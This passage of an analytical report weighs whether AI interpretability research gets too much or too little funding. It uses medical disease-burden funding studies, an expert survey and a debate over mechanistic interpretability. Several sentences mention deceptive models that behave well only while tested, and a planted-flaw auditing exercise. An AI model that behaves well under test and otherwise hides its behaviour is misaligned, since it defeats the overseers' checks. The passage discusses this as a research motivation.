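If an agenda is a dead end, its weight is zero and extra money is worth nothing at any budget. Donors rarely know this in advance, so they have to average over the possibilities. An agenda with a 10% chance of having a weight of 15, and otherwise no value, has an expected weight of 1.5. With a budget of $2 million, an extra dollar there is worth as much as one in the large agenda. If the chance is 5%, the extra dollar is worth half as much. The decision then depends on whether the chance is 5% or 10%, which few people could estimate with confidence. A cheap experiment that might expose a dead end can be worth more than this average suggests, since the donor can stop if it fails.

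### Comparing health research with the burden of disease

Medical researchers have long compared funding with a measure of need, usually the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. In 1999 Cary Gross and colleagues compared what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on particular diseases in 1996 with the burden of each disease. According to *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011), DALYs predicted funding better than any other measure Gross and colleagues tried but explained only 39% of its variation. For a single predictor, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. Funding was weakly associated with deaths.

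Gillum and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, using NIH funding in 2006 for 29 common conditions. Since the earlier comparison, the Institute of Medicine had recommended that the NIH give more consideration to disease burden. Even so, the share of variation in funding that DALYs explained fell to 33%, a correlation of about 0.57.

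Later results depend partly on how the NIH counts its spending. In 2008 it introduced a consistent method for estimating how much it spends on each disease. *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* describes two studies from after the change that both found a positive association between disease burden and funding. But in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) found that the best predictor of a disease's funding in 2019 was its funding in 2008. After they controlled for 2008 funding, neither burden nor changes in burden had a statistically significant association with 2019 funding.

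*Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to the whole world. It used a language model to match 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with 16 disease categories, then compared each category's share of papers with its share of DALYs. Cancers and neurological disorders had a larger share of papers than of DALYs, while cardiovascular diseases and maternal and newborn disorders had a smaller share.

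They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a correlation. It is zero when every disease's share of papers equals its share of burden, and it grows as the shares move apart. The divergence fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. When they recalculated it with the distribution of papers fixed at its 1999 level, the result was almost identical, but when they fixed the burden instead, the improvement disappeared. Research had hardly moved towards need, and the match improved mainly because infectious diseases, which had received too little research for their burden, became less of a burden.

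In the same study, papers with industry involvement tracked disease burden about as well as other papers, except in late-stage clinical trials, where the mismatch was larger and shrank more slowly. If interpretability is similar, company and university priorities may differ most in work close to a product. The analogy may not hold, however, because drug companies can patent and sell their results.

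Schmallenbach and colleagues assume that research should be distributed in proportion to disease burden. Under the logarithmic formula, budgets should match weights that include tractability, so this division is best only if progress is equally easy for every disease. Eye research shows why that condition can fail. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income, 2011–2021* reports that cataract and refractive disorders such as short-sightedness made up 90% of the burden it measured but 53% of the papers. Surgery and glasses already treat these conditions well, so much of the remaining burden comes from people who can't get treatment, and more clinics might help them more than further research would.

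Some of these methods would work for interpretability. Someone with several years of grant data could repeat Ballreich and colleagues' test by checking whether funding for sparse autoencoders follows the previous year's funding or the latest results. If past funding predicts current funding and the results don't, habit probably explains part of that agenda's share. That would be a reason to review the allocation, though it wouldn't show which agendas deserve more.

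The measure of need does not carry over to interpretability, which has no agreed equivalent of the DALY. Most of the harm that researchers hope to prevent has not happened, and they disagree about how likely it is. Interpretability agendas are also usually methods, and several methods can address the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and reverse engineering might all help to detect a deceptive model, so a researcher who could measure the expected harm from deception would still have to divide it among them. No interpretability agenda has a reliable estimate of burden. Some diseases lack one too, and *Research intensity for neglected tropical diseases and other infectious diseases* excluded yaws and Buruli ulcer for that reason.

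### Asking experts

Without a measure of need, funders can ask experts which research would benefit most from more money. The largest attempt to do this for technical work on AI safety and security comes from IAPS, the think tank that also published Delaney and colleagues' study. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided the subject into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area. About half of those who gave their background worked in academia.

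Respondents used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for two statements about each area:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

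O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They ranked the 76 areas with at least three ratings on each scale. The survey's interpretability category contained seven areas.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.5 |
| Transparency | 29 | 4.13 | 3.63 | 15.0 |
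| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.8 |
| Explainability | 40 | 4.00 | 3.43 | 13.7 |
| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 | 3.29 | 12.3 |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.6 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.9 |

Most of the areas at the top of the full ranking concern evaluation and monitoring, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and oversight of AI agents. The mechanistic understanding of how language models reason, which belongs to another category, came 12th. It scored 5 out of 5 for importance, but from only three people, and 3.5 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it probably needs a larger programme lasting several years. If they are right, the returns on funding it may increase at first, and a question about $10 million would undervalue it.

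Only six to eight people rated each area in the table, so small differences in rank mean very little. Validating methods scored 0.95 points higher than feature and circuit analysis, but even that gap may be unreliable, because its standard error is roughly 0.7. The amount of agreement may be more informative than the ranks. Respondents broadly supported validating methods, which was among the five areas with the most agreement in the survey, but were split over the value of feature and circuit analysis, which had the second-most disagreement.

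The tractability question comes closer to measuring underfunding than any count does, because it asks what an extra $10 million would achieve. But at an assumed cost of $250,000 per researcher per year, that would pay for 20 people for two years, which would double an agenda with 20 researchers but expand one with 200 by only 10%. O'Brien and colleagues did not tell respondents how much funding each area already received, so two people could rate the same area differently because they assumed different budgets.

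The promise score also doesn't measure value per dollar. Research that might prevent 200 deaths and research that might prevent a global catastrophe both pass the threshold for severe harm, and a respondent could give both a 5. Respondents may also favour their own subjects. All but one of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents were rating their own work.

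The survey also predates the changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its 2026 polls, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, CaML tells respondents that some questions are about where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more overall. That is the right distinction for a claim of underfunding. A panel of 15 alignment researchers took these polls before they opened to the public. One reader objected that the questions were worded so loosely that his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement, depending on how the terms were defined.

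A more useful survey would give experts the estimated budget of each agenda and ask them to divide an extra $10 million among them. It would then ask what they would cut if the total fell by $10 million, because wanting more money for every agenda doesn't show which ones they would prioritize. Recording which agenda each expert works on would let readers compare the answers of people who work on an agenda with everyone else's.

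### Whether interpretability gets too much or too little

In a prominent 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for more work on interpretability because developers can't reliably predict or rule out harmful behaviour in systems they don't understand. Testing a model from outside is especially unreliable for detecting deception, because a deceptive model may behave well during the test. Examining the model's internals would give researchers an independent check, as long as developers did not train the model to pass it.

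Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years. In one experiment at Anthropic, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But Amodei also thought that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Progress made after such systems are in use would be worth much less, so on this view interpretability research loses value with each year of delay.

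He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and called for many more academic and independent researchers, since much of the work needs little compute. He gave no estimate of current spending or of the right amount. He also wrote that his company, Anthropic, would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers value explanations, and that it was investing in interpretability start-ups. These commercial interests don't refute his argument, but they undermine the claim that companies have no commercial reason to fund interpretability.

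Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published the opposite view in AI Frontiers a few weeks later. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the field rests on a flawed assumption. It cites Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise sparse autoencoders. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If that growth has produced few tools that beat simpler methods, the next hundred researchers might do more good by testing or monitoring models.

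An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, considered whether people used interpretability methods in practice. Its author had never seen anyone in industry use GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that affect a model's decision. The author also acknowledged that most mechanistic interpretability research was not yet meant to be useful, which makes its lack of users weaker evidence against it. The test is fairer for probes and steering, which researchers promote as practical tools and companies have used.

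Nanda's own view has changed. Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His team at Google DeepMind wants more researchers who share its goals, at companies and universities, to take a pragmatic approach. That means choosing problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and suit their skills, then measuring progress on concrete tasks. This is an argument for moving researchers between agendas, whether the total number grows, shrinks or stays the same.

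Some researchers think these tasks will reward the wrong work. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with simpler methods that ignore a model's internals, so the projects that survive will be those that win on the task, whether or not they explain anything. This is a serious objection to judging all interpretability by short-term results, but it doesn't give funders a way to distinguish slow progress from failure. Supporters of ambitious work could help by publishing advance predictions of what their methods will reveal about a future model.

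Better counts would settle only a few of these disagreements. Staff numbers could show whether Google DeepMind and OpenAI really put few people on interpretability. Acceptance rates could help test Amodei's concern that mechanistic interpretability meets cultural resistance in academia. He cites reports that a machine-learning conference rejected a popular workshop on flimsy grounds. One workshop is weak evidence, but it would be stronger evidence if interpretability papers were consistently accepted less often than other papers of similar quality.

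The main dispute is about whether understanding a model's internals will make it safer. Amodei and his critics could disagree about this even if they agreed on every budget and headcount. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which surveys the evidence up to November 2026, says it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that other methods handle badly.

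The two sides may also be using different baselines. Suppose an extra million dollars produces 0.1 units of value in making AI more capable, 0.5 in interpretability and 0.75 in testing for dangerous capabilities. Both sides would then be right, because interpretability would be underfunded relative to work on making AI more capable and overfunded relative to testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Whether a grant replaces other money

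A grant adds less than its full amount to an agenda if it leads somebody else to spend less there. Let d be the share of the grant that replaces other money. The grant's effect per dollar is then:

(1 − d) × a + d × b

Here a is the value of an extra dollar in the agenda, and b is its value wherever the other funder now spends the money. The next table uses the small and large agendas from the start of this section, with invented values for displacement.

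| Grant | d | a | b | Effect per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large agenda; a company moves its money to product work | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Large agenda; another philanthropist moves money to the small agenda | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Small agenda; nobody else changes their spending | 0 | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

The large agenda is more underfunded, but a grant to it can do less good than a grant to the small one if a company responds by cutting its own spending on the large one. Such a cut matters much less if it comes from a philanthropist with similar aims.

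Displacement is most likely where a company would soon have paid for the work anyway. Amodei points out that the law requires explanations for some decisions, such as those on mortgages, so lenders can't use AI models they can't explain. A company that wants to sell to lenders therefore has a reason to develop tools for explaining its models. A philanthropic grant for the same tools might only make them available sooner. Developmental interpretability has less obvious commercial value, so a grant for it is less likely to replace company money.

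A grant can also attract other money, in which case d is negative. A philanthropist might pay for a first result that persuades a government to fund a larger project. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage outside investment just by naming research gaps as official priorities.

Evidence on how funders react to each other is easier to find in medicine. Ballreich and colleagues found that NIH funding closely follows past funding, which suggests that a large public funder may not adjust quickly when a philanthropist arrives. Schmallenbach and colleagues thought that if the US withdrew public money from international research, other countries with established research on the affected diseases might compensate in the short term. If they did, some of the American money would have been replaceable, at least for a while.

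A researcher could measure displacement in interpretability by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. The 41 shortlisted applicants whom the Alignment Project rejected would be a natural comparison for the 60 it funded, though only some of them work on interpretability. Two years later, the researcher would ask each applicant how much they had spent on the proposed work from all sources. Suppose the winners received $500,000 each and spent an average of $700,000, while the rejected applicants spent an average of $300,000 from other sources. The grant then added $400,000 to spending and replaced $100,000 that the winners would have raised elsewhere, so d is 0.2. The comparison is fairest among applicants whose proposals got similar scores, because those with much better proposals might have raised more money even without the grant.

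The same researcher should ask where any new staff came from. If a grant pays to hire two people from another interpretability group, the agenda gains two researchers without adding any to the field. Their old group may replace them, but this is harder when experienced people are scarce.

That comparison would miss a company that cuts its own team because outsiders have taken up the subject. Detecting this requires company staff counts from before and after a large outside grant, for the agenda that received it and for a similar one that did not. Suppose a company has 10 people on each agenda before the grant, and two years later has 9 on the agenda with the grant and 14 on the other. The first team shrank by only one, but the grant may have displaced five researchers, because the company might otherwise have hired four more. This estimate could still be wrong if the philanthropist chose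 the agenda because the company was already planning to leave it.
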